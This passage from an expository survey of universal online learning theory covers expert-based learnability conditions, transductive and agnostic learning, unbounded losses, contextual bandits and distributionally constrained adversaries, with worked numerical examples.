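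When H₁ is added to H₂, no single rule works any more, because a learner that sees only positive numbers now faces the thresholds problem. A single rule works again if all other measurable functions are added too, because the sequences that made a single rule impossible are then no longer learnable.

### Weighting a list of experts

For a class with an infinite VCL tree, Hanneke and Wang characterise the learnable processes through *experts*, which here are predictors that see the points but not the labels. (They define an expert as using only the current point, but the experts in their proof also use earlier ones.) A process satisfies *Condition A* if there is a countable list of experts e₁, e₂, … with the following property. For every labelling that fits H, there are numbers iₙ that grow without limit, with log iₙ = o(n), such that

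min over i ≤ iₙ of (1/n) · #{ t ≤ n : eᵢ is wrong in round t } → 0

with probability one. In other words, after n rounds, one of the first iₙ experts has a small share of mistakes, although it may be a different expert for each n.

In Condition A, the list may depend on the process, while *Condition B* requires one list that works for every process learnable for H. A process is learnable for H exactly when it satisfies Condition A, and a single rule learns all such processes exactly when H satisfies Condition B.

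To turn a list into a prediction rule, the learner gives expert i the initial weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. In each round the learner predicts the label whose experts have the greater total weight, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. When the learner makes a mistake, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes it is at most (3/4)ᴹ. An expert i with m mistakes still has weight 2⁻ᵐ/(i(i + 1)), which cannot exceed the total. It follows that

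M ≤ 2.41 · ( m + log₂(i(i + 1)) ).

(Hanneke and Wang state slightly different constants.)

The logarithm accounts for the extra mistakes made in finding an expert far down the list, and the requirement log iₙ = o(n) makes these a vanishing share of the rounds. If the right expert is at position 2^√n, for example, the learner makes about 4,800 extra mistakes in a million rounds, or 0.5 per cent, and the share keeps falling. If it is at position 2^(n/100), the share stays at about 4.8 per cent.

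For thresholds on a known sequence, expert 1 can always answer 0, and expert i + 1 can use the i-th point as its threshold. For any n, one of the first n + 1 experts is right in all of the first n rounds, so the vote makes at most 96 mistakes in a million rounds.

A list of experts for all sequences could contain the thresholds at every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. But n rounds of halving can separate 2ⁿ different thresholds, so the expert that fits may be at about position 2ⁿ in the list. The logarithm of that position is proportional to n, so the bound doesn't guarantee a vanishing share of mistakes.

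The same calculation connects Condition A with SMV. If a fixed sequence contains N(n) distinct points in its first n rounds, the class of all functions can label them in 2^(N(n)) ways. A list that covers every labelling satisfies log iₙ = o(n) only if N(n) = o(n), which is the SMV condition for a fixed sequence. Hanneke and Wang note that for the class of all measurable functions, both conditions reduce to SMV.

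The proof that Condition A is necessary builds a list of experts from any rule that learns the process. For each finite set J of round numbers, one expert runs the rule and reverses its prediction in the rounds in J. In every round, the expert feeds its own prediction back to the rule as if it were the true label. For example, if the rule would err only in rounds 1, 4 and 7 on some labelling, the expert with J = {1, 4, 7} reproduces that labelling exactly.

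Hanneke and Wang order these sets by the number of members times the largest member, which is 3 × 7 = 21 in the example. If the rule makes M mistakes in the first n rounds, the logarithm of the matching expert's position is at most of order √(Mn), which is o(n) because M is o(n). For example, if M is 1,000 after a million rounds, √(Mn) is about 32,000, or 3 per cent of n. When the original rule learns every learnable process, its experts form one list for all these processes, so Condition B follows in the same way.

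These conditions are much harder to check than the absence of an infinite tree. Condition B refers to the set of learnable processes, so we must already know something about which processes are learnable before we can apply it to a class.

### When no function fits the labels

In the *agnostic* setting, the labels can be arbitrary and even depend on the learner's predictions. No learner can then guarantee a vanishing share of mistakes, so success is defined by regret instead. The learner's *regret* against a labelling that fits H is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number that labelling makes. The learner succeeds if, for each such labelling, its long-run average regret is at most zero with probability one.

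Hanneke and Wang prove that, for any class, this harder task does not change which processes are learnable or whether a single rule learns them all. One direction is immediate because, if the labels fit H, the learner can be compared with the true labelling, and its regret is then its number of mistakes.

The proof of the other direction uses the experts built from sets of mistakes. These experts never use the true labels, so arbitrary labels cannot affect their predictions. For any comparison labelling, one of the first iₙ experts still reproduces it for n rounds.

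The weighted vote is no longer good enough, because its bound multiplies the expert's mistakes by 2.41. If the best expert is wrong in 20 per cent of rounds, the bound allows the learner to be wrong in 48 per cent. Hanneke and Wang therefore use Squint, an algorithm from Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*. Squint chooses an expert at random according to weights that depend on how far each expert is ahead of the learner and how much the difference has varied. With the initial weights 1/(i(i + 1)), its regret against expert i after T rounds is at most of order

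√(T · log log T + T · log i) + log i.

This is o(T) when log i is o(T). For thresholds on a known sequence, Koolen and van Erven's bound allows, in expectation, about 13,000 more mistakes than the best threshold makes over a million rounds, or 1.3 percentage points more, whatever the labels are.

The equivalence covers which processes are learnable but not how fast they can be learned. Suppose H contains two functions that differ at a point x, and the sequence repeats x forever. If the labels fit H, one label is enough to predict all the others. If fair coin tosses determine the labels, any learner makes 500,000 mistakes on average in a million rounds, while the better of the two functions averages about 400 fewer. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* proves that for any such class, no rule has regret o(√T) on every sequence.

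### Knowing every point in advance

A learner that knows the process may still not know which points will come next. In *transductive* online learning, it knows the whole sequence of points before the first round, and only the labels are uncertain. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule. Each day the airport has to decide whether to assign extra passport officers, without knowing how many passengers will come.

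For binary labels, an opponent picks the sequence of n points that forces the most mistakes in n rounds. The number of mistakes is n if the class has infinite VC dimension, stays bounded if the Littlestone dimension is finite, and grows like log n otherwise.

Thresholds belong to the logarithmic case. Suppose the learner knows that the points will be 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5 and 7, in that order. The opponent can force a mistake on 4 by choosing the label the learner didn't predict. Labeling 4 as 1 settles the label of 6 but leaves that of 2 open, while labeling it as 0 settles the label of 2 and leaves that of 6 open. The opponent can therefore force a second mistake in the next two rounds and, in the same way, a third in the last four. With about a million points in the corresponding order, it can force 20 mistakes.

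Hanneke and colleagues use one bound for all sequences of the same length. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* instead lets the bound depend on the sequence and studies how the number of mistakes grows along it. In the class with finite blocks, for instance, an opponent who knows n can force n mistakes by choosing a block with n points, but a learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any one infinite sequence.

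The 2026 paper also allows countably many labels instead of two. In a Littlestone tree for such a class, the two edges below each point may carry any two different labels. The counterpart of the VCL tree is the *LCLL tree* (level-constrained Littlestone–Littlestone tree). Its nodes also hold one more point on each level, and functions in the class can give each point either of two labels. Which two labels these are may depend on the labels of earlier points on the path. The result is again a division into three cases:

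- If H has no infinite indifferent Littlestone tree, some rule makes only finitely many mistakes on every sequence that fits H.
- If H has an infinite indifferent Littlestone tree but no infinite indifferent LCLL tree, the best guarantee grows like log T.
- If H has an infinite indifferent LCLL tree, no rule can guarantee a vanishing share of mistakes.

With two labels, a class that has an infinite tree also has an infinite indifferent one, but this can fail with infinitely many labels. A simplified version of the paper's example shows why this matters. The points form an infinite binary tree. For each finite path of k ≥ 1 steps from the top, the class contains one function that labels the points on the path 0 or 1 according to the direction taken, and labels every other point k + 1.

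An opponent who chooses the points during the game can walk down the tree and make every prediction wrong. But if the learner knows the points in advance and they all lie on one path, each deeper point shows which direction the path took at the points above it, so only the label of the deepest point can be uncertain. If the known points do not all lie on one path, at least one of them is off the function's path and has the label k + 1, which reveals k. At most 2ᵏ functions then remain, and the halving algorithm makes at most k further mistakes.

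The usual infinite game produces trees that need not be indifferent, so Hanneke and Wang designed a different game for a fixed sequence of points. In the version for Littlestone trees, the opponent names a later point in the sequence and offers two labellings of all the points up to it. The two labellings may differ only at the last point, and the learner picks one. The opponent must therefore commit to labels for all the points it skips, as indifference requires.

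The logarithmic bound comes from a counting argument like the one for known processes, but without batches. Once the game has stopped advancing, there is a largest number d of points at which the remaining functions can still branch as the tree requires. The learner gives each set of such points the weight 1/sᵈ⁺¹, where s is the round in which its last point occurs. The total weight starts at no more than π²/6, and every mistake at least halves it. Just before the last mistake up to round T, the total weight is at least 1/Tᵈ⁺¹, so the number of mistakes is less than (d + 1) · log₂ T + 2. For thresholds, this means at most 41 mistakes in the first million rounds.

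A learner that knows the process but not the actual points can still achieve a vanishing share of mistakes in the first two cases. Assuming that the space of points is countable, Hanneke and Wang show that every process is learnable for H if and only if H has no infinite indifferent LCLL tree. The agnostic version also holds, and when the learner knows the actual points, the regret is at most of order √T · log T.

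Condition A, however, does not carry over to infinitely many labels. The memorising rule learns every function on the sequence that moves to a new point in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever the labels are. But for any list of experts, some choice of labels violates Condition A. In the block from round 2ᵏ to round 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, let the label be one that none of the first 2^(2ᵏ⁺¹) experts predicts during the block. Such a label exists because these experts make only finitely many predictions. At the end of the block, each of these experts has been wrong in more than half of all rounds so far. For large n, they include the first iₙ experts, because log iₙ = o(n).

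When there are only two labels, an expert can infer the correct one from the fact that the rule's prediction is wrong. It can't do this with infinitely many labels, so Hanneke and Wang's agnostic learner for that setting uses experts that receive the true labels.

The paper leaves open which condition should replace Condition A when there are infinitely many labels. For the class of all measurable functions, the condition is SMV, as it is for binary labels. For general classes, no answer appears to have been published as of December 2026.

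## What if labels are noisy, unbounded or only partly seen?

Regret also makes sense when the comparators are all measurable functions instead of a restricted class. Blanchard and Jaillet (2022), in *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses*, let an opponent choose every label. The opponent may use the points and the learner's earlier predictions, but not the random bits behind the current prediction. The learner succeeds under a process if, for every measurable function f,

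lim sup (1/T) · Σ [ ℓ(Ŷₜ, Yₜ) − ℓ(f(Xₜ), Yₜ) ] ≤ 0 as T → ∞

with probability one, where ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the first T rounds. If a fixed function produces the labels, this is the old goal of a vanishing average loss. If the pairs of points and labels are i.i.d. and the loss is 0-1, it amounts to reaching the Bayes error.

SMV remains necessary when labels are noisy, because noiseless labels are a special case. Hanneke showed that CS is sufficient for bounded losses that are distances, and asked whether SMV is too. The answer depends on the label space.

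### Averaging out the noise

The capped nearest-neighbour rule fails on noisy labels because it copies them one at a time. In some label spaces, no rule that only repeats earlier labels can succeed. In an example from Blanchard and Jaillet, each label is a random corner of an equilateral triangle. A rule that repeats earlier labels always predicts a corner, which is on average 1.15 away from the next label, while the centre is exactly 1 away from every corner.

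A learner therefore has to pool the labels of many points, and any fixed function should be nearly constant on most of the pools. Blanchard and Jaillet first solve this for *totally bounded* label spaces, in which, for every ε > 0, some finite list of labels comes within ε of all the others. The numbers between 0 and 1 are an example. For a given ε, their rule works as follows:

1. Link each new point to a stored point, as in the capped rule, but delete most stored points after one use. Only with a small probability δ does a point get a second use.
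2. Cut the resulting tree after every H generations, so that it falls into clusters. A point that has already occurred more than H/ε times gets a cluster of its own.
3. In each cluster, choose a label from the finite list at random, with weights that shrink exponentially with each label's past loss in that cluster.

H is the number of rounds it takes for such a weighted choice to get within ε of the best fixed label on average. For two labels and ε = 0.1, H is 35 and δ is 1/700.

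With δ = 1 this would be the capped rule with two uses per point. The tree could double in every generation, and a large share of the points would always lie in clusters too young for the weights to have adjusted. With δ = 1/700, the expected growth over 35 generations is only about 5 per cent, so the tree consists mostly of long chains and few rounds fall in unfinished clusters.

For every δ > 0, the linking rule still learns all noiseless functions under SMV, so any fixed function rarely changes value across a link. Because every point is also fewer than H links from the top of its cluster, the function is nearly constant on most clusters. A second weighted choice combines the rules for ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding them one at a time. The combined rule succeeds under every SMV process, whatever the labels are.

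### Estimating a mean in finite time

For other bounded losses, the outcome depends on a simpler problem without points, in which the learner only has to compete with the best constant prediction. Blanchard and Jaillet call the relevant property *finite-time mean estimation*. For every η > 0, there must be a number of rounds, fixed in advance, after which some rule's expected average loss exceeds that of any constant by at most η, on every sequence of labels. They prove the following for every bounded loss that is a distance or a power of one (with exponent at least 1):

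- If the label space has this property, the learnable processes are those that satisfy SMV.
- If it does not, they are those that satisfy CS.

One rule learns all of them in either case.

Every totally bounded space has the property. So does the space of all whole numbers with 0-1 loss, even though no finite set of labels is close to all the others. In that space, the learner can choose only among labels that have already occurred, since always predicting any other label would have been wrong every time so far.

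The property fails in a space that Blanchard and Jaillet build from binary strings. For each k, the space has 2ᵏ labels that we call codes, one for each string of k digits, and 4k labels that we call signals. Each position in the string has four signals, two for the digit 0 and two for the digit 1. A code is at distance 1/2 from the signals that match its digit at their position. All other distances between different labels are 1.

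In round u, the opponent announces a random signal for position u. If the learner predicts a signal, it is right with probability at most 1/4, so its expected loss is at least 3/4. If it predicts a code, the digit matches with probability 1/2, and the expected loss is again 3/4. But the code that matches all k announced digits would have lost 1/2 in every round. The learner's expected loss therefore exceeds that code's loss by at least 1/4 per round for k rounds, and the opponent can make k as large as it likes.

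This matters on the doubling sequence, which satisfies SMV but not CS. The opponent can restart the game in the block at each new point, with k equal to the block's length. The comparator that gives each point its best code then stays ahead of the learner by 1/4 per round forever. With two labels and 0-1 loss, a weighted choice makes at most √(n · ln 2 / 2) extra mistakes in expectation over a block of n rounds. Over the first million rounds, that adds up to at most about 1,450 extra mistakes, which raises the mistake rate by about 0.15 percentage points.

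The general proof uses the fact that a process outside CS can, with positive probability, keep entering regions it has not visited before and be in them for a fixed share of the time. Under CS, a countable list of functions approximates all others, and the learner can compare their losses over the whole past instead of starting over in each region.

### When one error can be enormous

All these results assume a bounded loss. Suppose the labels are real numbers and the loss is the absolute error. A sequence stays at one point except in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it visits a new one. The label of a point that first appears in round t is either t or −t, decided by a coin toss. Whatever the learner predicts in that round, its expected error is at least t, so its expected average loss over the first t rounds is at least 1. The sequence visits only seven points in the first million rounds,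 so if the loss could not exceed 1, the memorising rule's average loss over those rounds would be below 0.00001.

Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, prove that for any unbounded loss, even with noiseless labels, a process is learnable if and only if, with probability one, it visits only finitely many distinct points. The memorising rule then makes finitely many errors, each of finite size, so it is optimistically universal. The same holds when labels stop arriving, because the rule makes no errors after the last new point.

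The condition excludes even independent uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1. We can cut the interval at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that the k-th cell from the right has probability 2⁻ᵏ, and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether its label is 4ᵏ or −4ᵏ. The process typically first reaches cell k around round 2ᵏ. A single error of about 4ᵏ then raises the average loss to about 2ᵏ.

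Hanneke had already shown that a process is learnable here exactly when it visits finitely many cells of every countable partition. It remained to show that any process with infinitely many distinct points enters infinitely many cells of some such partition, and Blanchard and colleagues construct one at random. For each k, they scatter tiny subintervals with a total length of about 2^(−k−1) across the interval. These subintervals are short compared with the gaps between the distinct points seen by some late round. By that round the process has very probably produced at least 4ᵏ⁺¹ distinct points, and the chance that all of them miss the k-th scattering is then at most e^(−2^(k+1)). So with probability one, the process hits every scattering from some k onwards. Each of its points lies in only finitely many scatterings, because the scatterings' total lengths have a finite sum. Sorting points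 by the last scattering that contains them therefore gives the required partition.

Arbitrary labels can make learning harder still. Blanchard and Jaillet show that learnability again depends on whether some rule can compete with the best constant prediction, this time in the long run. If such a rule exists, the learner can run a copy of it at each point, so every process with finitely many points is learnable. Otherwise, no process is learnable, not even one that repeats a single point. Such a rule exists whenever the loss is a distance, such as the absolute error.

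Under squared error, no rule can keep up with every constant prediction when the labels are unbounded real numbers. If the label is a large number M, predicting 0 instead of 1 increases the absolute error by 1 but the squared error by 2M − 1. An opponent can choose the sign of each label by coin toss and make each label so large that its round outweighs all earlier ones. The learner then infinitely often fails to predict the correct sign, and each time it falls far behind the constant 1 or the constant −1. This argument requires labels that keep growing. If the labels at each point are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, predicting the average of the labels seen so far at that point succeeds on every process with finitely many points, as Blanchard and colleagues note.

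### Limits on the size of labels

Blanchard and Jaillet proved that bounding the long-run average size of noiseless labels does not make every SMV process learnable, answering a question from Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke. One counterexample is a sequence that stays at one point, with label 0, except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it visits a new point. A coin toss decides whether the new point in round t has label 0 or t. The average label never exceeds 2, but the learner's expected error at each new point is at least t/2, so its expected average loss keeps returning to about 1. The sequence even has convergent relative frequencies, since it spends almost all its time at one point.

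The condition that works is *empirical integrability*. For the absolute error, it requires that for every ε > 0 there is a threshold M such that labels of size M or more contribute at most ε to the long-run average size. The last example violates this condition, because a label of size t in round t contributes 1 to the average by itself. The condition holds for bounded labels, for labels whose p-th powers have a bounded average for some p > 1, and for stationary labels with a finite mean. In the example with uniform draws, labels of size 4ᵏ have an infinite mean, but labels of size 1.5ᵏ have a mean of 3 and so satisfy the condition.

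Under empirical integrability, all the results for bounded losses still hold. For noiseless labels, Blanchard's unmodified capped rule with k = 2 learns every SMV process. It copies each label at most twice, so a rare, enormous label can spoil at most three predictions. For arbitrary labels, the exact condition is again SMV if finite-time mean estimation is possible within every ball of the label space, and CS otherwise.

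For squared error, a label's size is measured by its square, so the labels in stationary ergodic data need only a finite second moment. Earlier work by Györfi and Ottucsák required a finite fourth moment.

### Seeing only the chosen action's reward

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a point, called the context, and chooses an action. It then sees only that action's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. An online shop, for instance, learns whether a customer buys the product it recommended, but not whether the customer would have bought another. In the long run, the learner's average reward must be at least as high as that of every measurable *policy*, a function that assigns an action to each context.

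*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* considers rewards whose distribution depends only on the context and the action. It shows that with a finite number of actions, at least two, the learnable processes are still those that satisfy SMV, and that one rule learns them all.

The rule depends on a new result that a process satisfies SMV exactly when it satisfies CS after one deletes every repeat of an earlier point, while still dividing by the total number of rounds. This gives another optimistically universal rule for noiseless labels, which memorises repeated points and applies Hanneke's online rule for CS processes to new ones.

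In a bandit problem, a few visits to a context may not reveal its best action, so remembering past outcomes is not enough. The learner can either generalise, by looking for a policy that does well across many contexts, or personalise, by running a separate bandit algorithm for each context. Generalising suits rare contexts and personalising suits frequent ones. The rule groups rounds by how often the current context has occurred (1 to 3 times, 4 to 15 times, and so on) and tests both strategies on a small random sample of contexts in each group. Near round one million, the sample includes about 3 per cent of the contexts. The rule then uses the results to choose a strategy for the other contexts in the group.

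With a countably infinite set of actions, SMV is no longer sufficient, and the exact condition is CS. Suppose that at each point of the doubling sequence, one action earns 1 and all others earn 0. If the good action for a block of n rounds is drawn at random from n² actions, the learner has at most a 1/n chance of finding it before the block ends. With uncountably many actions, no process is learnable. Even if the context never changes, the learner can try only countably many actions, and if the good action is drawn uniformly from an interval, then with probability one the learner never tries it.

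Both examples rely on rewards that change abruptly between similar actions. If the expected reward is a continuous function of the action, every CS process is learnable for any infinite set of actions. SMV is again sufficient if the actions form a totally bounded space, such as prices between 0 and 1, and similar actions have similar expected rewards to the same degree in all contexts.

### Rewards that change over time

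With finitely many labels or actions, arbitrary labels and partial feedback together reduce the set of learnable processes, though neither does so alone. In *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) let the distribution of rewards change from round to round. They prove that no single rule is then universally consistent under every learnable process if the contexts come from the interval between 0 and 1, or from any other space where some distribution gives every point probability zero.

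The proof shows that generalising conflicts with personalising. A safe action always earns 3/4. An uncertain action earns 0 or 1, decided by a single coin toss for each context, so it earns the same amount whenever that context returns. The process draws a long list of random contexts and goes through it m times in the same order. Together, these m passes take as long as everything before them. Then there is a much longer stretch in which no action earns anything, after which the process starts a new list.

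For fixed m, this process satisfies CS and is therefore learnable. At every late round, a universal rule must do as well as the policy that always plays safe. During the first pass, trying the uncertain action loses 1/4 on average and brings no gain yet. With m = 32, a learner that tries it on every context is behind by about 0.008 per round at the end of each first pass. The idle stretches make gains from earlier lists negligible, so the shortfall never vanishes. The rule must therefore almost stop exploring on first passes. It then discovers too little to offset the loss from exploring on the second pass, and the same argument applies to each later pass, including the last.

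Once exploration is rare enough, the proof fixes the contexts and rewards so far and starts again with m doubled. Repeating this forever produces a fixed sequence in which each new context returns more and more often. The sequence satisfies SMV, and a learner that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each context succeeds on it. But the rule assumed to be universal keeps choosing the safe action, although the uncertain one earns 1 in about half of the contexts. At the end of every stage, its expected average reward is at least 1/32 below that of the best policy.

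For any fixed ε > 0, Blanchard and colleagues give a single rule whose long-run average regret is at most ε under every SMV process. The impossibility theorem implies that no method can combine these rules to reduce this regret to zero on every learnable process.

The set of learnable processes lies strictly between CS and SMV. An exact condition is known for the strongest opponent, whose rewards may depend on all earlier contexts, actions and rewards. Level i divides each stretch of rounds from 2ᵘ to 2ᵘ⁺¹ into 2ⁱ equal periods and counts a round only if its context is new in that period. Higher levels have shorter periods, so they count more repetitions. The process is learnable exactly when the counted rounds satisfy CS under some schedule that moves to ever higher levels. A learner that knows the schedule generalises on the counted rounds and personalises on the others. Blanchard and colleagues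 leave the exact condition open for weaker opponents, whose rewards may depend only on the time or on the contexts so far.

The table lists the exact conditions. Changing rewards include all the kinds of opponent above, and "finitely many points" means with probability one.

| Setting | Learnable processes | One rule for all? |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless labels, bounded loss | SMV | Yes |
| Arbitrary labels, bounded loss, finite-time mean estimation possible | SMV | Yes |
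| Arbitrary labels, bounded loss, finite-time mean estimation impossible | CS | Yes |
| Noiseless labels, unbounded loss | Finitely many points | Yes |
| Arbitrary labels, absolute error on the real line | Finitely many points | Yes |
| Arbitrary labels, squared error on the real line | None | Not applicable |
| Noiseless labels, unbounded loss, empirical integrability | SMV | Yes |
| Arbitrary labels, unbounded loss, empirical integrability | SMV if finite-time mean estimation is possible in every ball, otherwise CS | Yes |
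| Bandit, finitely many actions, fixed reward distribution | SMV | Yes |
| Bandit, finitely many actions, changing rewards, countable context space | SMV | Yes |
| Bandit, finitely many actions, changing rewards, contexts from an interval | Strictly between CS and SMV; exact condition known only for the strongest opponent | No |
| Bandit, countably infinitely many actions, fixed or changing rewards | CS | Yes |
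| Bandit, uncountably many actions, no continuity assumption | None | Not applicable |

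## What if an opponent must draw each point from a permitted set of distributions?

Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 are easy to learn from independent points, but an opponent who picks every point can force a mistake in every round. An intermediate model lets the opponent pick a distribution instead of a point. A set U contains the permitted distributions, and each round has three steps:

1. The opponent picks a distribution from U.
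2. A random draw from that distribution produces the point. The learner sees the point but not the distribution.
3. The learner predicts a label and then sees the true one, which the opponent also controls.

If the permitted set U contains a single distribution, the points are i.i.d. If U contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same point, the opponent can choose any point each round, as in Littlestone's model. In *Online Learning* (2011), Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari studied the cases in between.

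The learner competes with a known class H, and its goal is stricter than before. For every ε > 0, there must be a horizon beyond which its expected regret over T rounds is at most εT against every permitted opponent.

### Smoothed online learning

In *smoothed online learning*, the best-known case, no permitted distribution may put much more weight on any set than a fixed *base measure* μ₀ does. For some number σ between 0 and 1, every μ in U satisfies

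μ(A) ≤ μ₀(A)/σ for every measurable set A.

Suppose the base measure is length on the interval from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.01. The opponent can confine the next point to any interval of length 0.01, but not to a shorter one. To keep halving the interval of thresholds that still fit the labels, the opponent needs points that land inside it. After seven halvings, this interval is shorter than 0.01, so even the best-aimed draw can miss it. After 20, at most about one draw in 10,000 lands inside it.

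If the labels fit some threshold, the learner can predict using the midpoint of the interval that could still contain it. Each mistake then at least halves the interval. After 27 mistakes, the chance of another is below one in a million per round, so the expected number of mistakes in a million rounds is below 28. In general, the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most about log₂(T/σ) + 2.

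For other classes, the bound depends on the VC dimension d. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that some learner's expected regret, for arbitrary labels, is at most of order

√( T·d·ln(T/(dσ)) ) + d·ln(T/(dσ)),

apart from even smaller logarithmic factors. For thresholds, with σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the first term is about 4,300, or 0.43 per cent of the rounds. Making σ ten thousand times smaller raises it only to about 5,300. They also show that for some classes no learner can do much better, since the regret is at least of order √(dT·log(1/(σd))).

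The proof compares the opponent's points with independent draws from μ₀. In each round, draws from μ₀ serve as candidates, and each is accepted with probability σ times the density of the opponent's distribution relative to μ₀. Smoothness keeps this probability at or below 1. An accepted candidate has exactly the opponent's distribution, and the overall chance of accepting each candidate is σ. With σ = 0.01, the chance of rejecting 2,000 candidates in a row is about two in a billion. Over a million rounds, the opponent's points therefore very probably all appear in a list of two billion independent draws. A finite set of functions that approximates H closely on the whole list also approximates it closely on the opponent's points, so the learner can run a weighted vote over that set.

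### The same distributions can suit one class and not another

Smoothness does not depend on the function class, and a learner can succeed without smoothness for some classes. Suppose the points lie in a square, and in each round the opponent picks a vertical line across the square and the point is drawn uniformly from that line. The set of these distributions is not smooth with respect to any base measure. If the label depends only on whether the point's height exceeds a threshold, the choice of line doesn't matter, and the learner can succeed because the heights are i.i.d. If the label depends instead on a threshold for the horizontal position, the opponent controls that position and can force mistakes by repeated halving.

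Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, therefore ask which pairs of H and U are learnable. For thresholds on the interval, they show that the smoothness condition can be weakened in two ways. It only has to hold for intervals, because the points where two thresholds disagree form an interval. The upper bound on an interval's probability also need not be proportional to the interval's base measure, as long as it goes to zero when the base measure does.

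### Opponents who plan ahead and opponents who react

An *oblivious* opponent fixes all distributions and labelling functions before the first round. An *adaptive* opponent may choose them in response to earlier points and predictions. (The definition of regret also differs slightly. An oblivious opponent's learner competes with the function that has the fewest expected mistakes, and an adaptive opponent's learner with the best function in hindsight.)

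Blanchard and Kpotufe's results for VC dimension 1 show that letting the opponent react can make a decisive difference. For example, let the points be finite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The opponent chooses any list, and a uniformly drawn number is added to the end to form the point. Each function in H has a secret list, and it labels that list and its beginnings 1 and everything else 0.

An oblivious opponent must fix the secret list in advance, so each new number has probability zero of continuing it correctly. A learner that always answers 0 is therefore right in every round, with probability one. An adaptive opponent can wait for the point and toss a coin for its label. If the label is 1, the opponent names that point as the next list to extend, and otherwise it keeps the same list. The longest list with label 1 is always consistent with all the labels so far, yet every learner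 is wrong in half of all rounds on average.

Against oblivious opponents, the condition for learnability uses a tree similar to Littlestone's. Each node has a distribution, either from U or a mixture of distributions in U, and each of the two edges below it has a function from H. Under the node's distribution, these two functions must differ with probability at least ε, and every function further down either branch must agree with the function on that branch's first edge, except with probability at most ε/3. If H has finite VC dimension, the pair (H, U) is learnable exactly when these trees have bounded depth for every ε > 0.

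If there is no limit, the opponent can follow a random path. In each round, the two functions disagree on the point with probability at least ε. When they disagree, the learner can only guess, so its expected share of mistakes is at least ε/2. For noiseless labels, the proof begins by pruning the tree until functions further down agree almost perfectly with those above them. The last function on the path then fits nearly all the labels, so the opponent could have chosen it in advance.

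If the depth is limited, the learner can work in epochs:

1. Build the deepest tree from the functions that fit all labels so far, using a slightly relaxed definition.
2. Treat the functions at the bottom of the tree as experts and take a weighted vote.
3. Once the epoch is long enough and every expert has erred in more than a share 2ε of its rounds, start again.

Each restart lowers the maximum depth. Otherwise, joining the old and new trees under one node would produce a valid tree deeper than the supposed maximum. The joined tree would be valid because the old tree's functions all differ noticeably from the target on the epoch's distributions, while the new tree's functions nearly agree with it. Finite VC dimension ensures that observed error rates are close to expected ones for all functions at once.

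An **adaptive opponent** gains an advantage from seeing each point, which a tree fixed in advance does not capture. To account for this, Blanchard and Kpotufe assign levels to finite sets of labelled points, for a fixed ε. A data set has level 0 or higher if some function in H fits it. It has level k or higher if permitted distributions can put probability ε, or arbitrarily close to it, on its *critical region*, which is the set of points that can be added with either label to give a data set of level k − 1 or higher. The pair is learnable exactly when, for every ε > 0, the levels have an upper limit k(ε). This holds for every class, whatever its VC dimension.

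When the labels fit H, the learner predicts the label that leaves the higher level. If the current level is k, the probability that the next point keeps the level at k under both labels is below ε, since otherwise the level would already be k + 1. At any other point, a mistake lowers the level. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most εT + k(ε). When U contains every distribution, the level is the Littlestone dimension and the rule is Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm.

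If the number of levels is unlimited, the opponent can keep aiming at the critical region and choose each label by a coin toss. Each point that lands there causes the learner half a mistake on average and uses up at most one level. In the example with lists, every new point lies in the critical region and the levels never run out.

For linear classifiers, which split a Euclidean space by a flat boundary, the same sets U are learnable whether or not the opponent reacts. The condition for learnability is the same as for thresholds, with slabs between parallel boundaries replacing intervals. A single learner also succeeds for every learnable U without knowing which U the opponent is using. When the labels fit the class, this learner finds the two regions whose labels are already certain and predicts the label of the region nearer to the new point.

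This is consistent with Hanneke and Wang's result that no single rule learns thresholds on every process. Their learner may know the order of the points. Here, if U contains a point mass for each point of one halving sequence, the opponent can visit those points in any order and force a mistake in every round up to any chosen horizon. Such a set is unlearnable, so the single learner does not have to handle it. Blanchard and Kpotufe leave open whether every class has such a learner.

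### Sets that work for every class of finite VC dimension

Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, determine which sets U make every class of finite VC dimension learnable. The condition is *generalised smoothness*. There must be a base measure μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(z) → 0 as z → 0, such that every μ in U satisfies

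μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) for every measurable set A.

Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(z) = z/σ. Some permitted sets of distributions satisfy only the general version. For example, suppose the points lie on a circle of circumference 1, and the opponent may place a peak anywhere, with density 1/(2√x) at clockwise distance x from the peak. The density is unbounded, but a set of points with total length z has probability at most √z.

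Blanchard and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary using only *generalised thresholds*, which are thresholds for an arbitrary ordering of the points and have VC dimension at most 1. Let μ_U(A) be the smallest upper bound on the probability that any permitted distribution gives to A. If all generalised thresholds are learnable, μ_U must go to zero on any sequence of sets that shrinks to the empty set. CS requires the expected upper frequency to go to zero on any such sequence.

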